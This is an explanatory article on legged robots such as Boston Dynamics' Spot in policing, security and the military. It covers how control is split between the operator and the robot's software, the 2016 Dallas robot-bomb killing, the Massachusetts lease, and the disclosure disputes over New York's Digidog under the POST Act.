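# Legged robots in policing, security and the military: weapons, autonomy and oversight

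## What a legged robot does by itself and what its operator does

A legged robot, or quadruped, is a machine that walks on four legs. These robots grew out of American military research: Boston Dynamics, an engineering company in Massachusetts, built a prototype called BigDog in 2005 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2019 the company began selling Spot, a much smaller robot. Spot's main market is industrial (Pusic and Garon, *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing*, 2024), and most buyers use it to inspect factories, building sites and energy plants. Police forces in New York and Seattle have also bought it, and Los Angeles approved a private foundation's gift of one to its police. Ghost Robotics in the United States and Unitree in China sell similar robots, and armies and border agencies have bought or tested legged robots.

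Police usually describe legged robots as remote-controlled, meaning that a person directs the robot's movement and tools through a live video link while software keeps it balanced. Public debate tends to overlook the software's role, which is considerable. An officer operating Spot does some tasks alone, shares others with the software, and has no part in a few. Many disputes over legged robots, including those over arming them, depend on which tasks fall into each group.

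### Spot as police buy it

Without added equipment, Spot is about the size of a large dog. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*, it weighs 33.8 kg with its battery, is 1.1 metres long and stands about 60 cm high when it walks. Three motors drive each leg. Its top speed is 1.6 metres a second, about as fast as a brisk human walk. A battery lasts about 90 minutes, or about an hour if it also powers equipment on the robot's back. Five cameras around the body give the operator a view in every direction, and five pairs of depth cameras measure the distance to objects within about two metres.

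Police generally want more than the basic robot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Government & Public Safety Kit* (2023) adds a jointed arm with a gripper, a camera with 30-times zoom, a thermal camera and a dedicated radio. The arm is nearly a metre long and can lift up to 11 kg, but only 5 kg continuously when half extended. The operator holds a tablet with an eight-inch touch screen and a joystick on each side. The complete robot weighs 50.5 kg. The kit adds about 17 kg of payload, the term for anything attached to the robot. That is most of the maximum of just over 20 kg recommended on the company's support page, though its sales page gives a maximum of 14 kg.

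Pusic and Garon put the price of a bare Spot at roughly $75,000, but police versions cost several times as much. The Los Angeles Police Foundation offered the city's police a $278,000 robot, which the city council approved in 2023. New York paid about $750,000 that year for two robots and supporting technology. Seattle paid $360,000 from a federal grant, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026), and plans to buy a second. Payloads and service contracts probably explain much of the gap. Seattle's robot went to the arson and bomb squad, which needs the arm and sensors more than the legs, judging by the title of KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026).

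### Legs against tracks

Bomb squads already had robots on tracks or wheels, so the case for Spot depends on what legs add. Spot climbs steps up to 30 cm high and slopes up to 30 degrees, and it can step across rubble. But tracked robots climb stairs as well. *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), the New York City Police Department's public policy on these machines, covers both Spot, which the department calls Digidog, and PackBot, a tracked robot that also handles stairs and uneven ground. PackBot is lighter than Spot (about 26 kg against 32 kg) and faster (up to 9 km/h against less than 6 km/h), and its arm lifts up to 20 kg, nearly twice as much as Spot's.

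Boston Dynamics advertises Spot as easier to operate than tracked and wheeled machines, because the software handles the terrain and the operator only has to steer. This is a seller's claim, but it is plausible. NYPD lists difficult terrain and entanglement in debris among the common problems of ground robots, and an operator who can see only what a camera shows would struggle to deal with either. Spot's reach also helps, as its gripper can get to 1.8 metres, well above any door handle.

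Legs add to a robot's price, and the robot's motors have to work to keep it standing. A tracked robot whose motors stop will normally stay where it is, but Spot falls down. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) warns that a robot without motor power can neither stand nor balance, and that it may tip over on stairs or a slope. The NYPD lists stairs, slippery floors, cords, bright obstacles and the loss of the radio signal among the things that can make its robots fall.

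### A building search, step by step

Suppose a man has barricaded himself in an upstairs flat and the police want to know where he is before anyone goes in. An officer stands outside with the tablet, and the robot is at the open street door.

The officer uses a joystick to set the direction and speed of the robot's body. Software reads the sensors, picks each foothold and adjusts all twelve leg motors to keep the robot upright. If a foot slips, the legs may make sudden movements that the officer did not command, and the manual lists these recoveries among the hazards to people nearby.

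In the hallway, a second piece of software helps the robot avoid obstacles. According to Boston Dynamics' *How Spot Avoids Obstacles*, the robot by default tries to keep about 7.5 cm between itself and anything near it, even when the officer steers straight at a wall. The officer can widen that margin by up to 50 cm, but the robot may then refuse to go through a doorway. Spot's depth vision reaches two metres, which gives a little over one second of warning at full speed. It has blind gaps at the rear corners and may miss things that move. Spot may still walk into people, and the company tells bystanders to assume that it could move unexpectedly at any time. The arm has no obstacle avoidance.

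An officer steers Digidog on stairs while its software controls the climbing. The NYPD lists "stairs" as one of the robot's movement modes, along with walk, crawl and quick-step.

To open the door of the flat, the officer drives Spot to within 1.5 metres of it, square on, and opens a menu on the tablet. The officer touches the handle on the video image, marks which side the hinge is on, picks the type of handle and the way the door swings, and presses a button. Spot then walks up, grasps the handle, opens the door and goes through by itself, while the officer waits for a message that it has succeeded. Spot cannot sense anyone behind a closed door, and it switches off its detection of moving objects while it opens the door and passes through. The manual advises everybody to stay three metres away.

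The robot cannot open many doors by itself. The door must be between 76 and 101 cm wide and need less than 70 newtons of force to open. The gripper's depth sensor does not detect glass doors or some black ones. The robot also needs 2.3 metres of clear floor to pull a door open and 1.8 metres to push one, with no stairs inside that space, which would rule out the landings in many apartment buildings. In those cases an officer can work the arm by joystick, or somebody has to open the door another way.

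Once the robot is inside, the officer looks through its zoom and thermal cameras and decides whether a shape on the floor is a man or a heap of clothes. If it is a man, the officer talks to him over the robot's two-way audio, and the officers decide what to do about him. If a chair blocks the view, the officer can select it on the screen and set the angle of the grip, and the robot may complete the grasp itself.

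By this point the officer has steered, marked a door, chosen a chair and watched video, while software has done nearly all of the moving. NYPD tells the public that its operators keep "continuous control" and that the trained operator works the arm by "directing each movement based on live video feedback". The first statement is fair if control means steering. The second fits less well with the manufacturer's manual, which recommends preset routines over direct control wherever possible for jobs like turning a valve or opening a drawer. Even under direct control, according to the manual, software coordinates all the arm's joints and corrects for balance, so the gripper can briefly move faster or slower than the operator asked. NYPD may well forbid the presets, but then its officers are working the arm in the way the manufacturer advises against for those jobs.

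### In, on and out of the loop

Spot can also navigate autonomously, meaning that it follows a route or reaches a destination without a driver. With a feature Boston Dynamics calls Autowalk, a person drives the robot along a route once, and the software then repeats it. Each route must start at a printed marker, similar to a QR code, so that the robot can match its stored map to its surroundings. The robot can replan its path around new obstacles, and it can open doors whose details the operator entered while recording the route. Since January 2026, if Spot detects someone on a security patrol, it can also stop, turn on its lights, take ordinary and thermal pictures, send an alert and walk on.

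Three terms from the debate over autonomous weapons describe how much control a person has over a machine's actions. With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot act until a person approves the action. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody is in a position to stop it in time. The right label for Spot differs from one function to the next, and sometimes from day to day for the same function, so it is a mistake to apply one label to the whole robot, as people often do.

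| Function | Officer driving by tablet | Robot repeating a recorded route |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and foot placement | Software; human out of the loop | Software; human out of the loop |
| Obstacle avoidance | Software; human on the loop | Software; on the loop if someone is watching, otherwise out |
| Following a route | The officer steers | Software; on the loop if someone is watching, otherwise out |
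| Opening a door | Software, after the officer marks the door and approves; human in the loop | Software, from details recorded earlier; on the loop or out |
| Recognising a person | The officer, from the video | Software detects that someone is there; a person reads the alert |
| Choosing a target | A person; Spot has no such function | No such function |
| Using force | A person; the manufacturer prohibits weapons | No such function |

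The legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating Police Robots*, using a finer scale. In teleoperation, a person controls everything from a distance. In assisted teleoperation, the robot helps, for instance by avoiding walls. Under supervisory control, the robot goes to a place by itself while a person monitors it and can override it. Under executive control, a person sets a broad goal and the robot carries it out, as with an unsupervised patrol. They note that one robot may operate at several of these levels, depending on the task. They also report that scholars disagree over how much, if at all, a robot's level of autonomy should matter to regulators.

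Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop should matter for at least some functions, but the label alone shows less about the person's control than it seems to. When a robot opens a door only after an officer presses a button, the officer is fully in the loop, but neither the officer nor the robot can see what is behind the door. A person on the loop needs a stop that works. Spot responds to a stop command within a fifth of a second, but the emergency stop cuts the power and the robot collapses. Its arm may swing out to its full length, and a robot on a staircase may fall down it, so an operator who knows this has a reason to hesitate before using the emergency stop.

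The last two rows of the table are reassuring for Spot. Its manual prohibits any use "as a weapon or to enable any weapon", and the NYPD states that its robots carry none. Recognising a person is the task to watch, because it comes just before choosing a target and has already begun to shift from the officer to the software. Detecting that somebody is present is very different from identifying them, and the NYPD rules out facial recognition on its robots. Other companies have already mounted guns with target-detecting software on legged robots, leaving a person only the decision to fire.

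### When the radio link fails

All of this depends on a connection between the tablet and the robot, which thick walls and basements can interrupt. The NYPD lists poor video transmission as a common limitation of ground robots. Boston Dynamics' police kit includes radios that connect the robot directly to its operator without a local network. The radios can also form a mesh, in which each one relays the signal to the next. The US Department of Homeland Security took first responders to El Paso to try out a Spot-based robot with such networks, according to a notice that Newsroom America carried in October 2026.

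If the link drops, Spot's standard behaviour is to sit down and switch off its motors. On a level floor this is about as safe as a failure can be, except that it leaves a robot worth a few hundred thousand dollars in the flat with the barricaded man. On a staircase the robot can fall.

An operator can also set a robot to walk back by itself along the path it came if it stops receiving commands, to try to regain the signal, according to Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*, a guide for software developers. The operator has to switch this setting on, and it lapses if a colleague takes over the controls without switching it on again. The main safeguard is a distance limit, which the robot measures in a straight line from where it lost contact, so on a winding route it may walk much further than the limit. A separate emergency timer can still make it sit down on the way. If it gets stuck, it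 may keep trying until the battery runs low, and if someone has since blocked the path, it may end up somewhere worse than where it lost contact.

The company acknowledges that a robot using AutoReturn will very likely be "walking around unsupervised". Because the operator can no longer see what the robot is doing, route-following changes at once from a person steering to a human out of the loop. This can happen only if AutoReturn is turned on in the robot's settings. The NYPD's policy covers signal loss as a cause of falls and promises manual operation throughout, but it doesn't mention this setting. A department that wants to promise continuous control would need to keep AutoReturn off and accept that a robot will occasionally be stranded.

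### How functions arrive after the sale

Spot's abilities in 2026 differ from those its first buyers paid for. Autowalk came in an early software update, Release 1.1, and Boston Dynamics limited it to single floors in that version. Release 2.0 made the robot more reliable on stairs, including open and grated ones. It also changed the software so that when someone attaches a new payload, the device can send the robot its weight, its shape and the services it offers, with no further set-up.

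Some functions need both a software update and a payload. With version 4.1, in 2024, Spot could recognise and avoid carts, wires and ladders, but only if the customer had also bought an add-on computer, according to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases updates for Spot robot dog, Orbit fleet management software*. Boston Dynamics warns in *Hazard Avoidance*, another developers' guide, that Spot's ordinary sensing might miss thin wires and glass walls. McDonald and Yu, two engineers on the Spot team, say the remedy uses AI foundation models, large general-purpose models that can recognise hazards the programmers had not listed in advance.

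The largest step towards police work came with version 5.1, which Boston Dynamics released on 20 January 2026 and which added the security patrols (The Robot Report, *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 with new Spot Cam*, 2026). The company announced that a robot could now pause, redirect or end a mission "based on what it sees, no operator needed". The release also let a Spot without an arm pass through automatic doors and, after some work on site, through doors with access control. Boston Dynamics developed these features for industrial sites, and a police force may never switch them on, but police use the same model of robot.

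Spot's management software, Orbit, interprets inspection pictures with models that run on Boston Dynamics' own servers, so the company can improve them or teach them new inspections without the customer updating Orbit. So far the models do tasks like reading gauges and spotting pallets. eWeek's *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog ‘Spot’ to See, Think, and Act* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics added Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model meant to let the robot work out what to do in a cluttered room instead of following a script.

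This is a problem for anyone who approves a robot once, based on what it did in a demonstration. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring NYPD to add to its policy whenever it puts the robots to a new use. The duty applies only when the use changes, though, and the robot may have gained the ability months earlier. Payloads raise the same problem in hardware. New York's gas and radiation sensors attach to a robot that supplies up to 150 watts at each of two ports, and a different kind of device could use the same mounting rails and power. The manufacturer's prohibition and the buyer's own rules are what keep weapons off Spot.

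## Bomb-squad robots, the Dallas killing and the first police lease, to 2020

In July 2016, Dallas police killed a man with a bomb-squad robot they had armed using plastic explosive and a library book. Arguments about armed police robots in the United States have referred back to the killing since. The robot's manufacturer, the Northrop Grumman subsidiary Remotec, offered weapon mounts as accessories, whereas Boston Dynamics forbids its customers to arm Spot. Remotec's catalogue included fittings for a modified 12-gauge shotgun and for 37 mm and 40 mm launchers, according to WTVR's *How police used robot, explosives to take out Dallas sniper* (2016). The Dallas officers used none of these.

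### Bomb squads and surplus machines

Bomb squads use tracked and wheeled robots to inspect or disable explosives, but police soon began using them for other tasks. In 2009 Seattle's police department listed SWAT operations (raids and armed standoffs) and surveillance among its robot's uses, according to a presentation that The Intercept (2016) cited. The robot was a Remotec Andros, the same make as Dallas's. It weighed 193 kg and cost almost $200,000.

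Many departments did not have to pay such prices, because the Pentagon gives police its surplus equipment through the 1033 program. Police received 479 bomb-disposal robots this way between 2006 and 2014, according to *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a briefing for Congress (James, 2016). Reuters counted 451.

Police had also used robots before 2016, including to apply force, though not to kill. In 2014, officers in Richland County, Ohio, watched a robbery suspect through a robot's camera during a nine-hour standoff, then used the robot to spray him with tear gas. In 2015, police in San Jose used a bomb-squad robot to bring a phone and a pizza to a man threatening suicide on a motorway bridge (Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter*).

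### Why the Marines shelved their walking robots

Legged robots started out as load carriers. DARPA wanted BigDog to carry soldiers' loads over ground too rough for vehicles. It could carry about 150 kg, more than its own weight, but people could hear its petrol engine from hundreds of metres away.

Its larger successor, the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), was developed under a $32 million contract. DARPA wanted it to walk 32 km in 24 hours without refuelling, and the Marines tested whether it could obey spoken commands and follow a patrol by itself. It was still too noisy. Discover's *Walking Military Robots Stumble Toward the Future* quotes a spokesman for the Marines' Warfighting Lab calling it "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". The Marines were also unsure how they would repair one in the field.

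Spot was the quiet alternative, with an electric motor instead of an engine. DARPA staff taught Marines to operate an early version at Quantico, Virginia, in September 2015, according to the U.S. Marine Corps. It could carry only about 20 kg, and someone had to steer it constantly. Stars and Stripes reported that the Marines had shelved both machines by the end of the year.

These faults matter much less to a bomb squad. A camera weighs little, and police officers expect to steer a robot themselves.

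### Dallas, 7 July 2016

On the evening of 7 July 2016 about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest against the police killings of Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota. Just before nine o'clock Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist who had served in Afghanistan, got out of his car and began shooting at police officers. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians, according to Police1's *Timeline*. He fled into El Centro College and shot the fifth officer from a second-floor window. Officers followed his trail of blood and trapped him around a corner at the end of a hallway.

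Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked to Johnson for four hours from about nine metres away, with only drywall between them. Johnson falsely claimed that he had planted bombs. He and the officers exchanged more than 200 rounds during the standoff. When Gordon offered him a chance to speak to television crews, Johnson said the talking was over, as Gordon recalled in Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026).

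David Brown, the police chief, had told the SWAT team to find a way to end the standoff without exposing another officer. *Standoff* (Thompson, 2020), a book about the case, describes how the team weighed its options. Tear gas would probably have brought Johnson out shooting, and many officers had no gas masks with them. Firing heavy rifles through the walls would have meant guessing where he was, and students might still have been in the building. One of the team's robots could carry a shotgun, but it moved slowly and Johnson might have disabled it first. The officers also decided against waiting, because he could have charged them in a narrow hallway with little solid cover.

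Jeremy Borchardt, the team's explosives specialist, had recently been using a robot to place small charges on doors. He proposed putting a pound (about 450 g) of C-4, a plastic explosive, on a robot and detonating it beside Johnson. His sergeant, Josh Hertel, objected. The team normally measured its charges in grams, and Hertel feared that a blast this large would injure officers. If they moved back to avoid it and the device failed, Johnson, whom they had contained for the moment, might escape. Borchardt replied that the department's general orders let officers use any available weapon once deadly force was justified, so an officer who lost his pistol in a fight could pick up a rock.

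Hertel came to agree, and Brown approved the plan. Brown later said that his officers had improvised it in 15 or 20 minutes. He said he had asked how much explosive they were using and told them not to bring the building down, and that this "was the extent of my guidance" (DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016)).

The fullest account of what followed comes from interviews and police video that WFAA (2021), a Dallas television station, obtained after a long dispute over the records. Officers fixed the C-4 to the robot and steadied it with a book from the college library. They told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone. Borchardt drove it down the hallway by remote control, watching through its camera as Johnson crouched and then almost lay down in front of it. He pressed the detonator twice, and nothing happened. As he pressed a third time, a colleague pressed a backup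 detonator, and the charge exploded at 1:28 a.m.

Brown approved the killing, Borchardt steered the robot, and the charge could not go off until an officer pressed a button, so there was a human in the loop in the strictest sense. The objections to what Dallas did therefore concern the lack of rules and the distance between the officers and the man they killed, and have little to do with autonomy.

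It is unclear how and when the Dallas police got the robot. Brown said the department had bought it in 2008 for $151,000. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* (2016) reports that it came through the military surplus programme and cites social media posts dating its arrival to May 2016. Thompson mentions a robot on loan from ATF, the federal agency for firearms and explosives, at about the same time. The robot's origin matters for regulation because one option that James put to Congress, attaching conditions to surplus robots, would not affect a robot that a city had bought itself.

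### No policy, and no charges

The month after the killing, Gawker asked the Dallas police for any rules on using bomb-carrying robots against suspects. The department searched and found none, according to Gawker's *The Dallas Police Department Was Completely Winging It* (2016). The department's use-of-force policy had three pages on pepper spray and pepper balls and four on Tasers. The robot training materials that MuckRock obtained consisted of a seven-slide presentation from 2003, which did not cover arming the robot. Chicago's police told Gawker that they had no such rules either. The Los Angeles police produced rules for deadly force and for defusing bombs by robot, but none for using robots to deliver bombs.

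A written policy may well not have saved Johnson. Borchardt was probably right that the general orders covered what he proposed, and Charles Key, a retired Baltimore police lieutenant, told Gawker that the bomb was the only choice. But a policy would have settled in advance questions that the officers had to answer within minutes, such as how much explosive is too much and what to do about other people in the building. The danger to others was real, as two students were hiding in the college throughout the standoff and police did not bring them out until later on Friday.

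A policy might also have addressed the phone ruse. Police negotiators do send phones by robot, as in San Jose, and the method works only if the person inside believes the delivery is really a phone. Anyone who knows what happened in Dallas has a reason to refuse it. Critics writing in 2016 could not have raised this problem, because the officers' account of the ruse appeared in the press only in early 2018 (iNFOnews).

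That account came out the same week a grand jury declined to charge the officers, on 31 January 2018. The prosecutor said the case went to a grand jury because all police shootings there must (CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*). The authorities still withheld the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). A grand jury decides only whether to bring criminal charges, so its decision set no rule for other police forces.

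### A longer arm, or a different kind of force

Defenders of the Dallas decision see the robot as another way for an officer to use force, and argue that the choice of weapon hardly matters once the threat is serious enough. American courts ask whether an officer's use of force was objectively reasonable, and an officer may generally use deadly force against someone who poses an immediate threat of death or serious injury. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, compared the robot to a human sniper and saw no legal or ethical problem with its use in Dallas (Stanford CIS's *Use of robot to kill Dallas gunman spurs debate over killer tech*). The American Civil Liberties Union accepted much of this argument. Ezekiel Edwards, who directed its criminal law reform project, criticised Dallas for having no rules, but told Gawker that if lethal force is lawful, it makes no sense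 to insist that an officer apply it in person, especially at greater risk to the officer's life.

The counterargument is that distance changes the facts the law relies on. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, said that the legal framework "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats", according to Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police’s ‘Bomb Robot’ Raises Sticky Questions*. She asked what reasonable force means when the police are far away from the suspect. An officer who shoots an armed man in a doorway can say that she would otherwise have died, but an officer who kills him remotely from a van down the street can't, and has more time to consider alternatives.

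The strength of this reply depends on who else is in danger. Police may kill to protect other people as well as themselves, and a police sniper is often in little danger. So distance weakens the case for force only when it makes everyone, or nearly everyone, safe. If an armed man is alone in a house, the neighbours have been evacuated and the officers are behind armoured vehicles, he threatens hardly anyone until somebody goes in. Because a robot can go in instead, killing him with it would be very hard to justify, even though an officer who met him in the hallway might lawfully shoot him.

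Dallas was a harder case. Officers were standing within nine metres of Johnson, whose bullets went through the walls, and Brown feared that he "would charge us and take out many more" (Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016)). But Hertel believed that the team had Johnson contained, and some critics said at the time that the police should have waited as long as necessary. Whether they could have waited safely depends on how close Johnson was to charging, which the withheld transcripts might have helped to show.

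Distance can also save a suspect's life, because an operator who isn't afraid of being shot has no need to shoot first, and a robot that can deliver a bomb can usually deliver something less harmful. For this reason, a contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, was troubled that police would use a robot to kill when it also let them try non-lethal force. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, asked why the Dallas robot had not carried tear gas (Stanford CIS's *DALLAS*). According to Thompson's book, the team's reason that night was a lack of gas masks, an equipment problem that a department can fix in advance.

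The remaining worry is that police will come to use force by robot routinely. Edwards compared the robots to Tasers, which he said police adopted as an alternative to the gun and now use on people who are merely disobedient, because Tasers are easy to use. James quotes a defence analyst who made the same prediction about robots, saying that force becomes easier to use the further an officer is from its consequences.

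In 2023 Dallas was still the only known case of an American police force killing someone with a robot, according to *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023). Police in Maine had twice sent in robots with explosives during a standoff, to destroy property and clear a path to the suspect, without seriously injuring anyone. No federal agency counts such cases, so this record depends on press reports, though a second killing would be hard to keep out of the news. *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (Dallas Observer, 2023) suggests that police have not killed this way again partly because of the cost and partly because they seldom face such a situation. The Dallas police have kept the option, and San Francisco's police cited Dallas in 2022 when they asked for permission to use robots in the same way.

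### Spot on loan in Massachusetts

Three years after Dallas, the Massachusetts State Police became the first American police force to use Spot. Their bomb squad already had 18 robots worth $1.8 million, most of them on tracks, and used them every week, according to WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics' Spot The Robot Dog* (2019). The squad leased Spot for 90 days, ending on 5 November 2019 (Mind Matters, 2019). State police had already tried the robot by that April, when Marc Raibert, the head of Boston Dynamics, showed them using it at a technology conference, Entrepreneur reported.

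The lease prohibited any use that would "physically harm or intimidate people", and the state police said they had never armed any of their robots. Boston Dynamics preferred leasing to selling at this stage, partly because it could choose its customers and take the robot back from anyone who broke the terms. This was a stronger safeguard than an instruction in a manual, but the company could act only on breaches it heard about. The word "intimidate" is also hard to apply to police work, because one of the jobs the police had in mind was sending the robot into a room where an armed man was hiding, which may well intimidate him.

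The state police used Spot in tests and in two live incidents. They did not say where the incidents took place, whom they involved or what the robot did. A spokesman said only that Spot, like the squad's other robots, served as a "mobile remote observation device" for looking at suspicious objects and at places where an armed suspect might be.

The lease became public through a records request. The ACLU of Massachusetts noticed a Facebook post about a police robotics event in July 2019 and asked the following month for documents on the force's dealings with four robot makers. It says it received seven documents and no written reply. One was a large file of emails, and most of the others were purchasing records for different suppliers. The emails show some enthusiasm among the troopers. In June a lieutenant had sent a colleague an article about Spot going on sale, with the message "Dude, it's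 time". Emails released later suggest that the robot did not greatly impress the force (Gizmodo), though police in the state used Spot again in later years.

The request produced no policy on robots, and the state police would not say whether they had one. Kade Crockford of the ACLU called for both a policy and a state law, calling a company's terms of service "just insufficient". Thor Eells, who led an association of SWAT officers, thought existing law already covered much of this, because police need a warrant to send a robot into a house just as they do to enter it themselves. That is a fair point about searches, but a warrant does not govern what a robot may carry or who must approve its use.

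Calo, who had defended the Dallas officers, also wanted a policy. He saw little practical difference between Spot and an ordinary tracked robot such as PackBot, but he thought people react so strongly to a walking machine that police would be wise to say in advance what it is for. The public could then compare what the police did with what they had promised. People could not do this for the two incidents in Massachusetts, because the police had published neither a promise nor an account of what the robot did.

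## New York's Digidog: withdrawal, return and disclosure, 2020 to 2026

Unlike police in Massachusetts, New York's police had a legal duty to publish rules for a legged robot before they used one. In June 2020 the City Council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which requires the New York City Police Department to publish an *impact and use policy* for its surveillance technologies. That September the department leased a Spot, which officers came to call Digidog. The department did not publish a policy written for such robots until February 2026. By then one mayor had withdrawn Digidog, another had brought it back, and the council had amended the act.

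### Three deployments and the end of the lease

The fullest account of how the police used the robot comes from their inspector general, whose office is part of the New York City Department of Investigation, the city's anti-corruption agency. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) gives three deployments in 2021, a figure the police supplied. Press counts differ. The lease dated from 23 September 2020 and covered the Explorer, a version of Spot that Boston Dynamics advertised as "the most basic package".

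Videos of the robot at work in the Bronx in February 2021 and in Manhattan that April caused a public controversy. Some New Yorkers objected to the cost, and others, including elected officials, saw a threat to civil liberties. The sharpest criticism was that the robot was emblematic of how aggressive the police can be "when dealing with poor communities". Three deployments are too few to show whether the police used the robot disproportionately in poor neighbourhoods.

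In April 2021 Mayor Bill de Blasio's office ended the experiment, having concluded that the robot was "creepy, alienating, and sends the wrong message to New Yorkers". The decision was based on how the robot came across and set no rule on its use, so a later mayor could bring it back, as Eric Adams did two years later.

### What the POST Act requires

The act covers any equipment or software that can collect, keep, process or share audio, video, location, thermal, biometric or similar information for the police. A robot with cameras and microphones plainly qualifies. For a new technology the process runs like this:

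1. At least 90 days before first use, the department posts a draft policy on its website.
2. The public has 45 days to comment on the draft.
3. The police commissioner must consider the comments and publish a final policy within 45 days of the end of the comment period.
4. If the department later acquires an enhancement, or uses the technology in a way that the policy does not disclose, it must publish an addendum. The public has no right to comment on an addendum.
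5. Each year the Department of Investigation audits whether the police follow their policies, describes known or suspected violations and recommends changes.

The department had until 11 January 2021 to post its drafts for technologies it already had when the act took effect in July 2020.

Every policy must cover ten topics, including what the technology can do, the rules for using it, how long the police keep the data, which outsiders can see it, and any tests or reports on health and safety. The last topic is any unequal effect on protected groups, such as racial or religious minorities, but the 2020 text required the department to describe only the policy's effect, not the technology's. Since the law already forbids the police to write a biased policy, the department could comply by stating its commitment to fairness.

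The act requires no approval from outside the department. The commissioner must consider public comments but need not act on them, so the act works mainly through publicity, which depends on how the department classifies a purchase. If the department calls a robot an enhancement of something it already owns, the public loses the 90 days' notice and the chance to comment. If it decides that an existing policy covers the robot, it publishes nothing.

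### A robot filed under cameras

The department put Digidog in its policy on "situational awareness cameras", devices that let officers look into a barricaded or dangerous place before they go in. One of the four types in the policy was a camera on a remote-controlled robot. The policy described Digidog as able to transmit video and sound and to let officers talk to people nearby. It did not mention the robot's unusual mobility, its possible danger to bystanders, or that an outside company owned it.

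The department says that it issued this policy before it first deployed the robot. That can be true only of the draft, because the final version is dated 11 April 2021 and the police had used Digidog in the Bronx in February. The classification mattered as well, because the department signed the lease ten weeks after the act took effect. If Digidog was a new technology, a draft posted on the January deadline would have allowed first use on 11 April, so the Bronx deployment came too early. If it was one more camera of a kind the police already had, the 90-day wait never applied.

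The inspector general's first audit report under the act, the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report Assessing* (2022), used Digidog as its example of what can go wrong when one policy covers several tools. Several of the 36 policies the police had published covered whole groups of technologies. The police said that grouping had helped them meet the deadline, that many of the tools did much the same thing, and that officers would have fewer repetitive policies to memorise.

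The inspector general relied on the text of the act, which defines a policy as a document about "a surveillance technology", in the singular. The act's structure also supports the inspector general's reading. The act requires notice and comment for new technologies but not for enhancements, and if the police could place any new device in an existing group, they would hardly ever have to follow the procedure for new technologies. This is the better reading, though the singular noun alone would be weak evidence for it.

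Grouping also hindered the audit. The police gave the inspector general an internal list of their surveillance tools, but it grouped some of them and did not describe what each tool could do. Many policies repeated the same general wording. In 33 of the 36, the department said it knew of no health and safety issues, and it told the inspector general that it had done no new research on the question. The inspector general's office concluded that it could not carry out the full audit that the act required. It made 15 recommendations, including a separate policy for each technology, and the police rejected 14.

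### The return in 2023

On 11 April 2023 Adams and his police commissioner announced that Digidog was coming back. The department had bought two robots, both the Enterprise version of Spot, and its purchase records date from 18 January. In 2021 Boston Dynamics advertised that version as having extra safety options, self-charging and unlimited use of Autowalk, a feature that repeats routes.

The new robots also carried equipment that the leased one had lacked:

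- Both had an arm with its own camera in the gripper, and a 360-degree camera unit with thermal imaging, sensitive microphones and speakers.
- The department bought one laser scanner, which builds a three-dimensional model of the robot's surroundings.
- It also bought one gas detector, which monitors the air for dangerous chemicals as the robot walks. By May 2024 the police had not yet deployed a robot with this sensor.

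The department disclosed none of this. On the day of the announcement, it published five addenda to existing policies, covering four other new tools. It published two more in December 2023, but none of the seven dealt with Digidog's new equipment. The police argued that they did not have to disclose anything further because the 2021 camera policy already named the robot.

This defence is weak even if Digidog is correctly classed with the cameras. The act requires an addendum when the police acquire an enhancement, and a robot that can open doors and map a room in three dimensions can do much more than the one the policy described. Thermal imaging is the clearest case, since the act specifically lists thermal information. The gas detector is more debatable, because air readings count as "similar information" only on a generous interpretation.

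Complying would have caused the police little or no delay. If they had posted a draft on the day of the announcement, the 90 days would have ended on 10 July 2023, and they first used one of the new robots that month. The only earlier deployment was by the Fire Department, after a parking garage collapsed on Ann Street in Manhattan on 18 April. The inspector general counted five deployments in total, four of them by the police.

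In June 2023 the Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, complained to the inspector general that the tools announced in April needed new policies and public comment. The inspector general agreed about Digidog but accepted addenda to existing policies for the other tools, including the K5, a wheeled security robot that the police tried in Times Square station. In the inspector general's view, a new device needs no policy of its own if an existing policy covers everything it can do.

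The disagreement was therefore about whether an arm and legs count as surveillance capabilities. The police saw them as hardware for carrying a camera, and a legged robot does film in much the same way as a camera on a pole. The inspector general replied that Digidog can open a door or move an object and film what was behind it, so the arm lets the police collect information that a camera alone could not. This argument seems right for the arm but is weaker for the legs, because tracked robots also climb stairs.

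### What the officers' guide and the maker's manual added

Officers who operated Digidog had an undated, page-and-a-half guide from the Technical Assistance Response Unit, which runs much of the police department's technical equipment. The New York City Department of Investigation found that the guide did not match the public policy. The guide left out the policy's rule that only the Chief of Department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer, could authorise the robot's use. It also banned weapons on the robot, a restriction missing from the policy.

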